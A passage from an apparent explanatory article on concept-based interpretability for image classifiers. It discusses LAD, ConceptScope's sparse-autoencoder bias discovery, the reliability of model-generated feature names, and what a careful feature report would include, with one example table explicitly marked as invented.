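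Increasing the number of phrases from 10 to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956, which suggests that the shorter lists lacked something useful. The filters also let through some phrases that don't describe anything visible, such as "cold blooded" for a crocodile.

The results on medical images varied greatly. LAD's deletion score was 0.954 for photographs of the retina, higher than those of the methods with unnamed concepts, but only 0.418 for skin lesions. On the lesions, concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly covered the edge and the surrounding skin, while the classifier apparently relied on the pigment and texture inside. The vocabulary may be partly responsible, but it can't be the only cause, because CRAFT and FACE did even worse without named concepts.

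LAD's results on a vision transformer show why coverage needs both insertion and deletion tests. The listed concepts were enough to produce the prediction (insertion score 0.98), but removing them hardly affected it (deletion score 0.02). The transformer predicts from a summary vector, which kept information from the original image when Akash and colleagues removed concepts from the patches. The maps were also poor, with "large ears" covering an elephant's whole head.

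### Finding biases that nobody listed

Discovery can be useful for finding something unexpected in a set of images. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet and looked for features that were unusually strong in particular classes. They found, for example, that about 75 per cent of the photos of leatherback sea turtles were taken on beaches and only 15 per cent underwater.

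ConceptScope first separates features that are part of the object from those that accompany it. It covers the region where a feature is active, then shows only that region, and measures how the image's CLIP similarity to the class name changes:

alignment = ½ × (original similarity / similarity with the region covered + similarity of the region alone / original similarity)

The method averages this alignment over images of the class. In one photo of a freight car, covering the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, while showing only the train raised it to 0.27. The alignment for this photo is therefore ½ × (1.25 + 1.08), or about 1.17. Covering the railway tracks made almost no difference, and the tracks alone had a lower similarity than the whole photo. ConceptScope treats the train as part of the class and the tracks as context. It classifies a context feature as a bias if its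 average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context features.

On NICO++, a dataset with deliberately skewed backgrounds, 73 to 74 per cent of the images that ConceptScope retrieved for a known bias showed that bias, compared with 60 to 67 per cent for the best earlier method. ConceptScope also found unlabelled biases in the datasets. Necklaces often appeared with mannequins, and the class "ice skating rink" was associated with a feature named "New York City".

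Choi and Lim define a bias as a pattern in the dataset, so finding one doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. The 34 ImageNet classifiers they tested were most accurate on photos with strong features for both the object and the bias, and less accurate when only the object's features were strong. This would be expected if the classifiers used the background, but photos with unusual backgrounds may also be harder for other reasons. Changing the background of the same photos would be a better test.

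### Why two captioning models can agree on a wrong name

GPT-4o named each of ConceptScope's features from the five images that activated it most, with the inactive regions hidden. To check the names, Choi and Lim gave the same prompt to LLaVA-NeXT, another model that accepts images. The average similarity between the two models' names was 0.754 using CLIP's text embeddings and 0.862 using OpenAI's, which Choi and Lim interpret as strong agreement.

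But both models describe the feature's strongest images, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose a feature responds to sand and its top five images all show beaches. Both models might call it "sandy beach" and so agree perfectly, but the name would be too narrow because the feature also responds to deserts.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the names for different features are to each other. "Textured" and "knitted fringe" scored 0.81 with OpenAI's embeddings, although "textured" would also fit tree bark. A more demanding test would give someone only the name and ask them to predict which new images activate the feature.

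A wrong name could lead to a poor correction. If the "New York City" feature responds to tall buildings behind an ice rink, adding photos of rinks in Chicago would do little to balance the dataset. ConceptScope's classification of features as objects, context or biases doesn't use the generated names, so a wrong name wouldn't invalidate the pattern it found.

### Words or pictures

Names make a large dictionary searchable. Someone who suspects a background bias can search for "beach" among ConceptScope's 3,103 named features instead of looking through thousands of sets of pictures. A name is also easy to dispute. Anyone can see that the junkyard photo has no toaster in it, but with an unlabelled set of images, it is unclear what the feature is supposed to detect.

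People can also use names to change a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, using photos in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. It used five features for each class. They then kept only the features with names related to birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull", or only the others:

| Test images | All ten features | Bird features only | Other features only |
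|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

The names were accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds. This doesn't show that the "sparrow" feature detects sparrows specifically, because a feature for any small landbird would have worked as well. There were only ten features, so a person could also have sorted them by looking at their images.

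With unnamed features, nobody has to force a visual pattern into an unsuitable word. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) interprets features by checking which concepts recur in their top images, and describes one feature whose images came from several related categories, so a single class name would have been too narrow. But people can misread images, and two people may see different things in the same set. A name works best as a hypothesis about the images, shown beside them so that others can check it.

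### What a careful report would include

An entry for the "navajo" feature might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20,000 common English words, no phrases |
| Name confidence | "Navajo" 0.31, "pueblo" 0.30, "desert" 0.29; the nearest word to a random direction averages 0.18 |
| Example images | Of 20 chosen across the feature's range of activation, 15 show earth-walled buildings and 5 show red rock |
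| Counterexamples | Inactive for 19 of 20 pictures of Navajo jewellery |
| Stability | A close match in 4 of 5 training runs |
| Intervention | Setting the feature to zero changes the prediction for 3 of 100 kasbah photos |
| Left unexplained | The listed features supply 55 per cent of the positive contributions to the class score; the autoencoder misses 20 per cent of the variance in the embeddings |

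A reader could conclude from this entry that "earth-walled building" would probably be a better name, and that the feature is fairly stable but seldom decides the prediction. Even without the pictures, the close scores for "pueblo" and "desert" would be a reason to doubt the name. The examples need to include weak activations as well as the strongest ones.

The two figures for unexplained content measure different things. The classifier uses only the autoencoder's features, so the missing 20 per cent of the variance can't have affected its prediction. That variance would matter if someone used the same features to explain CLIP itself. The 45 per cent of the positive contributions that the list leaves out did affect the class score.

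A report should also describe any features it discarded. Choi and Lim kept only about 10 per cent of their dictionary, removing features that never activated strongly or were active in too many images. This makes the results easier to read, but the second filter could remove a pattern that appears in most of the dataset.

Features without a convincing name should stay in the chart, identified by a number and a few images. A reader would learn more about the landbird feature called "clic" from its images than from its name, and leaving the feature out would make the explanation look more complete than it is.
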